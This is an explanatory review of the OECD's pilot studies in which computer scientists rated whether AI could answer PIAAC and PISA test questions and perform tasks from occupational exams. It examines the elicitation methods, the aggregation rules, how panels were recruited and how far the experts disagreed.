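# The OECD's trials of expert ratings of AI: "AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2" (2023)

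## What the OECD tried and how the ratings were collected

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* is a collection of pilot studies on how to compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human skills. The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly high-income member countries on economic and social policy. It also runs some of the largest international tests of school students and adults. In the pilot studies, computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from those tests and do tasks from occupational exams. The OECD ran most of the studies in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and published the volume in November 2023. The ratings are now out of date, but anyone who tracks AI by asking experts will face the same choices of method.

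The volume comes from the AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project, which the economist Stuart Elliott led at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation. The project grew out of a meeting in May 2016 at which 11 computer scientists rated AI on an OECD test of adults. The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, hosted the meeting and lists the award as USD 26,740 on its grant page, *Comparing the Skill Levels of Computers with the Skills Possessed By Adults*. Elliott explained in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017) that the aim was to identify the questions that current computer techniques could answer and then compare that performance with that of adults at different skill levels. The raters paid particular attention to techniques that researchers had demonstrated but employers had not yet widely applied.

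The AIFS project set out to develop a regular measure from this one-off exercise. Its web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists two underlying questions: which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI and robots to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education would let most people develop them. Staneva, in *Overview*, the volume's opening chapter, compares the intended result to economic indicators such as the unemployment rate. Policy makers would get five to ten measures that non-experts could understand, covering the main abilities of AI and allowing comparison with people. The OECD would repeat the assessment at regular intervals, so it needed a method it could afford to repeat.

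### Why experts, and why human tests

AI researchers already had hundreds of benchmarks, standard sets of problems on which they run a system and count its correct answers. The volume calls such results direct measures. In the chapter on expert judgement, Baret, Révai and colleagues give several reasons for not starting with these measures. Most benchmarks covered a narrow task, and nobody had combined their results into broad abilities that would mean something to a ministry of education. Some skills that matter for people had no benchmark, and many benchmarks had no human score for comparison.

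A test for people solves the last problem, since the human results already exist. Its questions are also fixed and ordered by difficulty, and another group of raters can go through them again five years later. But in 2021 no AI system had been built for the OECD's tests, so the project asked computer scientists to estimate how one would do.

Human tests have a weakness too, because they leave out abilities that nearly all people share and machines may lack. One numeracy question asks the test taker to count packaged bottles in a picture. Most adults find this easy, and the arithmetic is easy for a computer as well. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the experts still gave AI their lowest rating on this question, because the packaging hides many of the bottles from a vision system. A low rating on such a question is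 therefore weak evidence of how well AI handles numeracy.

The project used two OECD tests. The Survey of Adult Skills, part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. Its first cycle tested about 250,000 people in 39 countries and economies. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and its 2022 round covered more than 80 countries and economies.

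Both programmes place questions and test takers on the same scale. A PIAAC question's difficulty score depends on the share of people who answer it correctly, and a person's score depends on the number and difficulty of the questions they answer correctly. The OECD divides the PIAAC scale into six levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5. Someone in the middle of a level can correctly answer about 67% of the questions at that level. The OECD can therefore ask whether AI would perform like a Level 2 or a Level 3 adult. PISA science also has six levels, numbered 1 to 6.

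For occupations there was no equivalent international test, so the project took 13 practical tasks from German and American exams that certify workers.

| Date | Test | Raters | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | PIAAC literacy, numeracy and problem solving | 11 experts | Ratings and discussion at a two-day meeting |
| December 2021 | PIAAC literacy and numeracy | 11 experts, six of them from 2016 | Online survey, then a four-hour online meeting |
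| September 2022 | PIAAC numeracy | 4 specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI | Online survey with revised instructions, then an online meeting |
| 2022 | PISA science, 20 questions | 12 core experts | Online survey, then an online meeting |
| 2022 | PISA science, the same 20 questions | 33 new experts | Online survey only |
| July 2022 | 13 occupational tasks | 12 experts | Online survey, then a three-hour online meeting |
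| September 2022 | 9 of the 13 occupational tasks | A small expert group | Online survey on separate capabilities, then a three-hour online meeting |

The core experts were a group of roughly 10 to 15 computer scientists who worked with the project over several studies.

### From many opinions to one

Expert elicitation uses structured procedures to collect experts' judgements and combine them into a group judgement. Baret and colleagues distinguish two types of methods for combining the judgements.

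In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk until they reach a common view, usually with a facilitator. This suits small groups and complicated questions. People who know less about a topic can defer to those who know more, and someone who has read an obscure but decisive paper can tell the others about it. But the group may settle on the view of its most forceful member, or become more extreme and more confident than its members were on their own.

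In mathematical aggregation, the experts fill in a questionnaire without meeting, and the organisers average their answers. This works for large groups and long lists of questions, and random errors partly cancel out. However, a plain average gives a guess the same weight as an answer from an expert in the relevant subfield. Organisers can weight experts by their results on trial questions, but valid weights are hard to obtain and being tested may discourage the experts.

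The 2016 meeting was close to a purely behavioural method. It gave the group time to work out what the rating task meant, but it involved travel costs, a small panel and little room for individual reflection on a long list of questions. The survey of 33 new experts on PISA was close to a purely mathematical method. For most of the other studies, the project chose a compromise between the two, a modified form of the Delphi method.

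In a classical Delphi exercise, each expert answers a survey alone and anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the group's answers, and everyone answers again. The rounds continue until the group agrees. Anonymity protects the ratings from dominant personalities, while the feedback allows people to learn from one another. The AIFS project added open discussion, because no single person could know every relevant system or result. In the December 2021 study the procedure ran as follows:

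1. The experts received the PIAAC questions one week before the survey opened.
2. They had two weeks to rate 113 questions online, 57 in literacy and 56 in numeracy. They could return to their answers during that time, and could write to the whole group by e-mail.
3. Each expert then received a handout with their own rating of every question next to the group average.
4. Ten days after the survey the group met online for four hours and went through the results, concentrating on the questions with the strongest disagreement. A group chat let people pass around papers and ideas.
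5. After the meeting the experts could reopen the survey and change their ratings.

None of the 11 experts revised their ratings after the meeting. Baret and colleagues suggest that the meeting had already served this purpose, because the experts explained their ratings there and often said how they would change them. The experts had also already answered many questions, and the team thought it impractical to push busy people to do it again. Later studies dropped the option to revise.

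In a Delphi exercise, the second round improves the ratings by letting experts revise them after discussion. Without that round, the published percentages reflect the opinions that the experts held before they heard each other's evidence, much as in an ordinary one-off survey. Any changes of opinion during the discussion are recorded only in the team's account of the meetings, and the project had to use that account alongside the ratings.

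### What a rater was asked

In 2016 the experts answered each question with Yes, No or Maybe. Some used Maybe when they did not know the answer, and others used it to mean a hesitant Yes.

For the 2021 survey, the team changed the wording to "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" Experts chose 0% (a firm No), 25%, 50% (Maybe), 75% or 100% (a firm Yes), or ticked a separate box if they did not know. A rating of 0% meant that the expert was quite sure AI would fail, 25% that the expert thought it would probably fail, and 50% that the expert could not say. The new PISA raters could choose any value from 0 to 100%.

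This scale combines the AI's ability and the rater's certainty in one number. At a meeting in March 2021, computer scientists and psychologists with survey experience endorsed it for that reason, since policy makers need to know about both. But the scale has no obvious rating for some views. For example, an expert who is certain that a system would get a question right on half its attempts can hardly choose 50%, because 50% means the rater doesn't know.

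The instructions asked the experts to imagine an AI system built with current techniques, meaning those whose capabilities and limitations the research literature already described. A development team would have up to USD 1 million and one year to adapt those techniques to the test, for example by training a system on similar questions or coding knowledge about charts and tables into it. The December 2021 instructions specified one imagined system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

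Some of the experts did not follow that last instruction. They judged each type of question as a separate small engineering problem, while others had in mind a system with a general ability to handle anything of the kind, and this was a large part of why the numeracy ratings diverged. Many also thought USD 1 million too little to be realistic. A meeting in March 2022 worked on the framing, and the second numeracy round and the PISA study used new instructions:

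- The imagined budget became that of a major commercial AI project.
- Raters could assume changes to the format of a question where the format was a trivial obstacle for a machine, such as having to click on an answer, provided that the skill under test stayed the same.
- Before rating anything, each expert described one system that would take the whole test, and then rated that system on every question.

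To explain what "the whole test" covered, the team wrote a short document describing the skill each test measures, the kinds of question it contains and what makes a question hard. It included nine example questions for PIAAC and ten for PISA, which were meant to work like a sample of training data and help experts picture the full range of problems. The number of examples was limited because PIAAC has a limited stock of questions and raters will read only so much preparatory material before an already long survey.

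The limits were different in the occupational studies. According to Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, the instructions allowed reasonable advance preparation of established techniques, and raters could assume any level of development effort. They judged whether AI could deliver the same end result as a worker, even if it used a different method. For a second question, they were given a list of the steps a person would take and judged which ones AI could do independently.

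Most surveys included questions besides the rating. Experts could explain each answer in writing, which gave the team material for the discussion. In 2021 the team also asked experts who doubted that AI could do a whole task to say which parts it could do, to handle cases like the hidden bottles. Few experts used that question, and the team dropped it. Experts were also asked for forecasts, ten years ahead in the 2016 study and five years ahead in the 2021 study, so both were for 2026. Five years is a span researchers know from writing grant applications.

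### Two ways of adding up the ratings

The project turned the individual ratings into a single figure by one of two rules.

Under the majority rule, a question counts as solvable by AI if most of the experts who answered Yes or No said Yes. For the 2021 and 2022 PIAAC data, answers of 75% and 100% count as Yes, answers of 0% and 25% count as No, and the main analysis ignores Maybe. Questions without a majority are excluded. The result is the percentage of test questions that most experts think AI could answer, which can be compared with the percentage that a person at a given level would get right.

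Under the average rule, the analyst averages all the experts' ratings for each question, including the doubtful ones, and then averages those figures across the test. The result is an average level of confidence, not a test score, so it is not directly comparable with human results.

The majority rule and the average rule can give very different results on the same data. If every expert rates every question at 75%, the majority rule gives 100%, because every rating counts as a Yes, while the average rule gives 75%. Now suppose five experts rate one question at 100%, 100%, 75%, 0% and 0%. Under the majority rule, AI can solve it, and the result doesn't reflect the two 0% ratings. The average is 55%, which suggests general uncertainty, although four of the five experts were certain.

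The volume uses the majority rule for its PIAAC results and the average rule for its PISA results, and gives the alternative calculations in an annex. A PIAAC literacy figure and a PISA science figure of the same size therefore do not mean the same thing. The OECD also computed versions of the PIAAC results that gave a 75% rating less weight than a 100% rating, or counted Maybe as half a Yes.

### Finding enough experts

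All of this relied on about a dozen people at a time. The team used the PISA science study to test whether it could recruit a much larger panel. It found 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries by asking the core experts for names and searching laboratory web pages and conference attendance lists. It also found 19 graduate students through university forums and the core experts.

| Group | Contacted | Interested | Finished the survey |
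|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by core experts | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Found by the project team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 189 | 63 | 33 |

The total makes the response look stronger than it was. The team approached 170 experienced researchers, and 18 of them, or about one in ten, finished. The 19 students, who made up nearly half of the final panel, answered an open call, and nobody knows how many others saw it.

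People recommended by a core expert made up 70% of the list and 77% of the experienced researchers who showed interest. Baret and colleagues cite the 77% figure to stress the value of personal recommendation, but their statistical test found no significant difference in response between recommended people and the others.

The approach came in two steps, on the theory that people who have agreed to something small will more readily agree to something larger. A first e-mail described the project briefly and asked about interest. Only those who replied positively received the details of the survey and of the reward. The team divided the 44 interested researchers at random into four groups of 11:

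- With an offer of EUR 800, more than half finished the survey.
- With an offer of co-authorship of a future report, fewer than one in five did.
- With both offers, the completion rate was the highest of the four.
- With no offer, the rate was low.

In groups of 11, "more than half" means at least six people and "fewer than one in five" means at most two. The difference suggests that money helped, but the groups are too small to show by how much. All the students were offered EUR 250. For ethical reasons, every respondent eventually received both the EUR 800 and co-authorship. When asked afterwards about their motives, respondents most often cited interest in the assessment and its questions, and ranked co-authorship last.

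Experts who withdrew usually mentioned a lack of time or interest. Business secrecy also made many industry researchers uncomfortable with the exercise, and the team thought they might need larger payments. Giving each expert only some of the questions would have shortened the survey but required an even larger panel. The team also could not send each question to the right specialists, because many questions called for expertise in both language and vision. Baret and colleagues concluded that repeating a large survey of this kind at regular intervals would be very difficult, if feasible at all.

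## Ratings of AI on reading, mathematics and science tests

The experts expected AI to do fairly well on all three tests. Their literacy ratings rose sharply between 2016 and 2021, in line with advances in the field. Their numeracy ratings fell over the same period, although nobody thought AI had become worse at mathematics.

### What the questions were like

The 57 literacy questions use texts that adults see at work and at home, such as job postings, web pages, newspaper articles and e-mails. None of the questions requires writing. At the lowest levels, the test taker finds one piece of information in a short text. Questions at Levels 2 and 3 involve longer texts and several steps. At Levels 4 and 5, the texts contain other information that looks as relevant as the right answer, and the test taker has to draw inferences and use background knowledge.

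The 56 numeracy questions also imitate everyday situations, such as managing a budget or interpreting figures in the news. The easiest take a single step, such as counting or understanding a simple percentage. Those at Levels 2 and 3 take two or more steps and may involve decimals, fractions or basic statistics. The hardest combine several types of mathematical information, often in a longer text. This test has more pictures, tables, graphs and maps than the literacy test, which made it much harder to rate.

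The project used 20 PISA science questions that the OECD had already released from the 2006 and 2015 rounds. Most consist of text and have multiple-choice or written answers, on topics such as nutrition, disease control and climate change. Easy questions ask students to recall simple facts. Hard ones ask them to explain a phenomenon with a scientific model, or to work out which hypothesis a study tests.

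The 67% success rate that defines a PIAAC level applies only to questions at that level. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (OECD, 2023), which reports the PIAAC ratings in full, states that an adult in the middle of Level 2 can answer 92% of Level 1 questions but only 26% of Level 3 questions. For the AI ratings, the team merged the two lowest levels and the two highest, leaving four bands of very unequal size.

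### Literacy

The table below shows the percentage of questions that AI could answer, according to the majority of the experts.

| Difficulty | Literacy questions | Literacy 2016 | Literacy 2021 | Numeracy questions | Numeracy 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% | 9 | 67% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 21 | 75% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 20 | 63% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 12 | 20% | 70% | 6 | 40% |
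| Whole test | 57 | 55% | 80% | 56 | 66% |

The percentages exclude questions on which the experts reached no majority, so the 80% for literacy in 2021 is 43 of 54 questions, and the 70% at Levels 4 and 5 is seven of ten. The 2016 percentages differ from those Elliott published in 2017 because Elliott averaged the ratings, whereas the team later recalculated the percentages under the majority rule.

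The rise from 55% to 80% fits the history of the field. From 2018 on, researchers built language systems on large models, such as GPT and BERT, that they had first trained on huge amounts of text, and results on language benchmarks improved quickly. According to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, the majority result for the six experts who took part in both years rose even more, from 48% to 85%, so a change of panel does not explain the rise.

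The rise is less clear in the experts' individual averages. The OECD reports a p-value of 0.08 for the difference between the two full panels, meaning that chance alone would produce a rise this large about 8% of the time. It calls this significant, although researchers usually require 5% or less. The majority rule exaggerates such shifts because a few changed votes can turn a narrow No into a narrow Yes. The direction of the change is believable, but the exact figure of 25 percentage points is less reliable.

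### What "90% of adults" means

On the whole literacy test, an average adult would answer 50% of the questions correctly, a Level 3 adult 67% and a Level 4 adult 86%. AI's rating of 80% falls between Level 3 and Level 4. The OECD still compares AI to a Level 3 adult, because their results are close in the three lower bands and the top band contains few questions.

On average across the participating OECD countries, 54% of adults score below Level 3, 35% score at Level 3 and 10% score above it. An AI system at Level 3 would therefore do better than 54% of adults and about as well as another 35%, or roughly 90% in total. Volume 2 correctly describes AI's estimated performance as "equal to or higher than that of 90% of adults". However, the abstract of *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* describes AI as potentially outperforming 90% of adults, which wrongly includes those at Level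 3.

The abstract does the same for numeracy, giving a range from 57% of adults (those at or below Level 2) to 88% (those at or below Level 3). The range is wide because AI's numeracy ratings do not follow the human pattern. A Level 2 adult answers 89% of the easiest questions, while the experts credited AI with 67%, or six out of nine. On questions at Level 3 and above, they rated AI on a par with Level 3 adults. The difficulty scale reflects what people find hard, so a single human level does not describe AI well when it has trouble with different things.

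### The apparent fall in numeracy

In 2021/22, most experts thought that AI could answer about two-thirds of the numeracy questions, down 14 percentage points from 2016. Volume 2 reports a fall of 16 points at Level 3 and 35 points at Levels 4 and 5, but the OECD's chapter on change over time reports a fall of 19 points at Level 3.

The OECD attributes this result to disagreement among the experts. Volume 2 describes two opposing groups in the first round of the new study. Five experts rated AI negatively on almost every question, and four gave mostly positive ratings. The more detailed PIAAC report counts four pessimists and four optimists among the first 11 experts. It counts a fifth pessimist only when it includes the four specialists who joined in 2022. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable.

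In an invented example, five experts rate a question at 0%, four at 100% and two at 50%. The majority rule ignores the two Maybes, so No wins five to four and the question counts as unsolvable. The average rating is 45%. If one of the experts who answered 0% switches to 100%, Yes wins five to four, the question counts as solvable, and the average rises to 55%. The average is more stable, but it hides that nine of the 11 experts were certain.

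Such accidents did not cancel out over this long test, because each expert in the two groups rated nearly all questions the same way. One expert who switches sides can therefore change the results for many questions in the same direction. Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing at the University of Memphis, thought in 2016 that AI could answer 70% of the numeracy questions, but in 2021 he put the figure at 2%. He explained that he had a much more general system in mind the second time.

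There were also few hard questions. At Levels 4 and 5 the experts reached a majority on only five, so each is worth 20 percentage points, and a fall of 35 points at those levels amounts to about two questions.

Among the six returning experts, however, the majority result rose from 54% to 93% at Level 3, and from 20% to 60% at Levels 4 and 5. Four of the six gave higher ratings than in 2016, one gave almost the same ratings, and the sixth was Rus. This is good evidence that the fall in the full results came from a different panel and a different reading of the task, but weak evidence that AI had improved at numeracy, since the change in the six experts' averages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65). The ratings therefore do not give a usable trend in AI's numeracy, which the experts thought, in the discussion, had probably changed little between 2016 and 2021.

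### One general system or many narrow ones

The experts disagreed mainly because some imagined one system for the whole numeracy test, as instructed, while others imagined a separate system for each type of question.

One of the disputed questions shows a salesperson's logbook of miles travelled. The test taker works out the travel expenses for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. Some experts rated AI highly on this question because developers could train an existing question-answering system on many similar tables. Others agreed that this would work for the logbook but gave low ratings because they doubted that the same system could handle all the other questions.

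The experts' ideas for building a system show the same division:

- One of the optimists proposed a set of specialised systems, each trained on one type of question, with a classifier that sends every question to the right one. The experts thought this was already possible with enough training data, but that small changes to the questions could make the system fail.
- An expert with middling ratings proposed separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving, which would work together on any question.
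- Some of the experts with lower ratings had in mind a single system that learns from text and images together across many types of task. Such systems were still at an early stage in 2021, which explains the low ratings.

The literacy test raised the same issue to a lesser degree. Some experts thought that "shallow" processing, such as finding the passage whose wording is closest to the question, would often be enough. Others assumed that a system would need to interpret the text's meaning to handle the whole test and similar questions outside it. Charts were also a problem. The experts split evenly on a Level 2 question that contains a newspaper article and two bar charts and asks for two countries whose values fall within a certain range.

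The experts found the literacy test much easier to rate than the numeracy test. Its questions resemble those in well-known benchmarks such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers questions about a passage of text. Numeracy questions like those in PIAAC had attracted less research, partly because they had little commercial use. The experts therefore had fewer published results to go on, though they did not consider these questions harder for AI in principle.

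### AI today or AI in a year

In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI rated the numeracy test again with the revised instructions. They found the task clear and understood that they had to rate one system on the whole test. Their ratings still differed widely. One expert was very negative, one was mostly positive and two were in between.

This time the experts disagreed about which date to rate AI for. The instructions let them imagine a development effort, and the field was moving fast. Google's Minerva and other language models adapted to quantitative problems had appeared within the previous year or so, and major laboratories were working on systems that could process both images and text. Three of the experts thought a development team would probably succeed in less than a year, and gave middle to high ratings. The fourth gave low ratings because existing techniques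 could not yet solve the test, but agreed that AI would probably be able to solve it within a year.

All four therefore expected much the same outcome. The development effort was meant to cover only adapting existing techniques, but when techniques improve every few months, it is hard to separate a year of that work from the progress made in the meantime. The OECD concluded that future instructions should use a shorter period.

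The four specialists' combined results were close to those of the original 11 experts, although 12 points lower at Level 2. The OECD takes this as a sign that neither the new instructions nor the different expertise had much effect on the group rating. The similarity may equally be a coincidence, because there were only four specialists and they disagreed for a new reason.

### How far the experts agreed

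The team measured disagreement by calculating each expert's average rating over a whole test, and then the standard deviation of these averages. If half the experts rated every question at 0% and the other half at 100%, the standard deviation would be about 50 points.

| Ratings | Standard deviation of experts' averages |
|---|---|
| Numeracy, 2016 | 22.3 |
| Numeracy, 2021 (11 experts) | 35.1 |
| Numeracy, 2022 (4 specialists) | 24.0 |
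| Literacy and science, all studies | 14.5 to 17.3 |

The revised instructions may have helped, since the figure for numeracy fell from 35.1 to 24.0. But that is still slightly higher than in 2016, when the instructions were less precise.

The standard deviation also misses some disagreement, because two experts can have the same average and disagree on every question. The size of the majorities is more informative. In literacy, an average of 78% of the experts who gave a Yes or No were on the majority side. In numeracy it was 62%, hardly more than chance would produce. If 13 people, about the number who gave a Yes or No to a typical numeracy question, each tossed a coin, the larger side would contain 61% of them on average. The experts were not guessing, but their majority answers in numeracy carried little information. When the OECD required a two-thirds majority, 48 of the 57 literacy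 questions met that threshold, but only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions did.

Many experts were also unsure of their ratings. In most of the studies, between 39% and 54% of the questions drew uncertain answers from at least a fifth of the experts. Uncertain answers were Maybe, Don't know or, on the continuous science scale, a value between 40% and 60%. The exception was the 2021 numeracy round, where the figure was 18%. The experts also disagreed most in that round, so their confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the ratings.

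The OECD describes the results as "quantitative disagreement, qualitative agreement", meaning that the experts' ratings differed but the experts largely agreed once they talked. It reports that both groups accepted that several narrow systems could solve the numeracy test, and that an AI with general mathematical ability was out of reach at the time.

The figures give this claim some support. We would expect people answering different questions to disagree strongly while being highly certain, and the change in Rus's ratings is a clear example. But Baret and colleagues report that kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low across the studies. And without revised ratings, the evidence for agreement is the project team's own account of the meetings, and the team was hoping to find a consensus.

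Some of the disagreement was also about AI itself. On the literacy test, the more optimistic experts thought that a budget of over USD 10 million would be enough to develop a system that could master the test. The pessimists replied that a general system would need major advances in language processing, so money was not the obstacle. Changing the instructions would not have settled this disagreement. The experts did agree on a narrower point, that specialised systems were feasible and general ones were not. That finding is useful to policy makers, but it does not give the percentage of test questions AI could answer.

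### Science and the value of a larger panel

The PISA science study compared 12 core experts with 33 new ones. The figures are average confidence ratings, not test scores.

| Difficulty | Core experts | New experts |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

Both groups were more confident about easy questions than about hard ones, and their ratings varied to a similar degree. The OECD concluded that more experts added too little to the results to justify the cost and effort of recruiting them. It decided to rely on small groups of familiar experts in future.

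That is a reasonable decision for a text-based test like this one, but the new experts were less confident at every level of difficulty. The gap grew from 5 points on the easy questions to 11 on the hard ones. With panels of this size and the usual spread of ratings, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, but a gap of 11 is less likely to be.

The new panel was also not fully independent of the old one, because core experts had recommended most of its experienced researchers. People who know each other's work may well share blind spots.

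The study in effect compares a small survey with a larger one, although the OECD also presents it as a comparison between group discussion and a large survey. The core experts' figures come from the survey they completed before their meeting, so the study provides little evidence about the value of discussion.

The team did not try a larger panel on numeracy, where the small one had failed. More raters would have reduced random error and made it less likely that a single vote decided a question, but they would not have settled whether to rate one general system or several narrow ones. With the 2021 instructions, a panel of 100 experts would mainly have given a more precise estimate of how many experts interpreted the instructions each way.

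## Ratings of AI on tasks from occupational exams

The dispute over numeracy arose because a system that can answer one test question may fail on the next. Tasks from the exams that certify workers seemed to avoid this problem, because a robot that can weld two pieces of aluminium to the required standard is useful to a metalworking firm even if it can do nothing else.

In the volume's chapter on occupational exams, Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman argue that a reading test measures a broad ability nobody can observe directly, and that its questions are useful because people who answer them well tend to do well at related tasks outside the test. Nobody can assume the same link for a machine. An occupational exam doesn't depend on that link, because its tasks are part of the job. Exam developers study which activities are most important and frequent in an occupation, and people who work in it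 help design the test. The pass mark also provides a human standard, the minimum a worker needs to enter the occupation, even where there are no data on test takers.

Occupational exams are based on the assumption that a person who can do one task can usually do similar ones. An examiner who watches a trainee nurse move one patient will therefore let that trainee move many others. A robot that moved the same patient would have shown only that it could move that patient in that room. Staneva and colleagues accept that an AI system's success on one exam task is weak evidence about others, so an assessment of whole occupations would need a far larger set of tasks. Such exams are also less common for managers, sales staff and farm workers, and they mostly test professional skills. An earlier review by Rüschoff found that only 9% of the assessment instruments in German vocational exams targeted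 social skills such as communication.

### The 13 tasks

The team chose six tasks from German exams and seven from American ones.

| Occupation | Task | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Metal technology specialist | Make a working assembly and record whether its parts have the right dimensions | German |
| Metal technology specialist | Weld two pieces of sheet aluminium into a T-joint | US |
| Cosmetologist | Perform chemical waving of hair | US |
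| Cosmetologist | Give a full manicure with a hand massage | US |
| Office management assistant | Analyse complaints with spreadsheets | German |
| Office management assistant | Write an e-mail to a manager about the analysis | German |
| Office management assistant | Create a flyer to given specifications | US |
| Dental assistant | Fill in a table of the groups of teeth | German |
| Dental assistant | Name two ways of performing a sensitivity test | German |
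| Dental assistant | Prepare instruments for sterilisation | US |
| Nurse | Move a partly paralysed patient from bed to wheelchair and back | US |
| Technical product designer | Draw proposals for modifying a kitchen tool | German |
| Technical product designer | Create a solid 3D model with design software | US |

The nursing task involves a stroke patient who is paralysed on the right side. The nurse has to confirm who the patient is, explain the procedure, and move the patient safely while keeping the body properly aligned. The task combines conversation with physical work in which a mistake could injure someone.

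In chemical waving, the cosmetologist wraps hair around rods and applies a solution that sets the wave. The exam tests whether the examinee knows the supplies and can place the rods correctly throughout a section of hair.

In the spreadsheet task, the office assistant finds several files in different folders and uses them to analyse a set of complaints. The assistant then writes the e-mail to explain the results to a line manager and propose solutions. This requires understanding the data, thinking of remedies and choosing a suitable tone, as well as using correct grammar.

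### The ratings of July 2022

Twelve computer scientists rated AI on all 13 tasks, using the confidence scale from the 2021 survey. Kalamova reports that their average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. Ratings were high for the dental assistant's tasks, since two of them require only factual knowledge. Ratings were much lower for tasks that need precise hand movements or advanced reasoning.

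Kalamova also reports a "full consensus" on nine of the tasks, four that AI could do and five that it could not. The term is too strong, because it requires only that at least seven of the 12 experts answered Yes or at least seven answered No, so a vote of seven to five would count. Twelve people answering Yes or No at random would produce such a majority about 77% of the time, or on ten of 13 tasks. The experts could also answer Maybe or Don't know, which makes a majority harder to reach, and they clearly were not guessing. On tasks with an average as high as 92% or as low as 10%, at most one expert can have given the opposite answer.

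The experts reached no such majority on the complaints spreadsheet, the aluminium weld, the manicure and the 3D model.

The experts' answers about the individual steps of each task gave more detail.

| Type of work | Feasible | In between | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and reasoning | Finding specific terms; correct grammar and spelling | Writing concisely for a particular reader; documenting work steps | Turning knowledge into a product design; communicating with patients; presenting new ideas |
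| Physical work | Choosing materials; keeping a workstation clean | Manicure techniques; assembling technical parts | Placing rods in hair; removing rough edges from metal parts |

Physical steps generally got lower ratings than steps involving language and reasoning. The experts explained that robots do best in controlled places such as factories, with rigid objects that are easy to grip. Working with hair is harder because hair is flexible and a machine that touches a person must also be safe. The language ratings became outdated sooner than the physical ones. After the release of ChatGPT, the experts told the team that it had closed part of the gap on moderately difficult steps.

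The experts were sometimes less confident that AI could do a whole task than that it could do the parts. They thought AI could do the physical parts of the manicure, but their average confidence in the complete task was only 35%. One possible reason they raised in the discussion is that errors build up over a sequence of steps. For example, a robot that succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time will complete all five only 59% of the time, if the failures are independent.

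Each expert's average rating over all 13 tasks fell between 30% and 73%, and ten of the 12 experts averaged between 40% and 60%. The four robotics specialists were more confident on average than the other eight, particularly about physical work in metal technology and product design. Both groups doubted that AI could move the patient or wave hair.

Kalamova warns against reading much into a comparison with only four specialists. The four include Guillaume Avrin, who had the highest average, while the other eight experts include José Hernández-Orallo, who had the lowest. If the remaining ten experts had all averaged 50%, these two alone would have put the specialists eight points ahead.

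### Short descriptions and missing details

The team chose exam materials of different lengths to see how much information raters need. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. For example, the manicure had a short description and an average rating of 35%, while chemical waving had a detailed one and a rating of 19%.

A short description may make a task look easier by leaving out the difficult parts. Or the manicure may actually be easier, because it requires less dexterity and raises fewer safety concerns than working with chemicals on someone's head. Each task had only one description, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right. To find out, the team would have had to give some raters a short description and others a long description of the same task.

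The experts supplied their own details where the task descriptions lacked them. The instructions for the 3D model did not specify the object, and a cup is much easier to model than a car. The description of chemical waving omitted the type of hair, which affects how long the product has to stay on. Several experts knew little about metalwork or cosmetology and searched the internet for explanations.

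The experts also had to decide what kind of robot to imagine. The team gave no guidance on hardware, so one expert could assume the best robotic hand in any laboratory while another assumed a machine that a salon could buy. Some experts wanted to rate the hardware separately from the AI that controls it, since the hardware was often the main obstacle.

Occupational exam tasks are more concrete than a numeracy test, but they still raise the question of generality. Raters have to know whether they are judging a machine built for one task or one that could also do the rest of the job. A welding robot on a car production line, for example, does one job extremely well but cannot handle the range of work a metalworker might face in a workshop.

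### Comparing capabilities, September 2022

Two months later, the team tried to separate the underlying abilities from the particular job. It kept nine of the 13 tasks, dropping written tasks and some with very limited descriptions, and added videos and a revised analysis of each task. The experts now rated the capabilities each task requires rather than the task as a whole. The team selected these capabilities from a list of 18 in *A Future that Works* (2017), a report on automation by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey.

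Each capability has three levels, from basic to human-like. For fine motor skills, a machine at Level 1 can handle simple, solid objects, one at Level 2 can pick up an egg, and one at Level 3 has high human dexterity. For every capability, the experts rated AI's current level and then the level a human needs for the task. The team calculated the share of capabilities in which AI reached the required level and averaged these shares across the experts.

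Suppose an invented rater gives the following answers for the nursing task:

| Capability | AI's level | Level a human needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 2 | 3 | AI is below |
| Mobility | 3 | 2 | AI is above |
| Fine motor skills | 1 | 3 | AI is below |
| Sensory perception | 2 | 2 | Equal |

If ties count in AI's favour, AI meets the requirement in two of the four capabilities and scores 50%; otherwise it scores 25%. Kalamova is inconsistent about how ties count. She defines the measure as the share of capabilities in which AI is equal or superior, but also writes that a capability scored 1 when an expert judged AI "superior" and 0 otherwise.

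The difference is large because a scale with only three levels produces many ties. If ties were excluded, even a machine with every human ability would score zero on a task that needs Level 3 throughout, because AI can never exceed Level 3. The team therefore probably meant to count ties, but the published description is unclear on this point.

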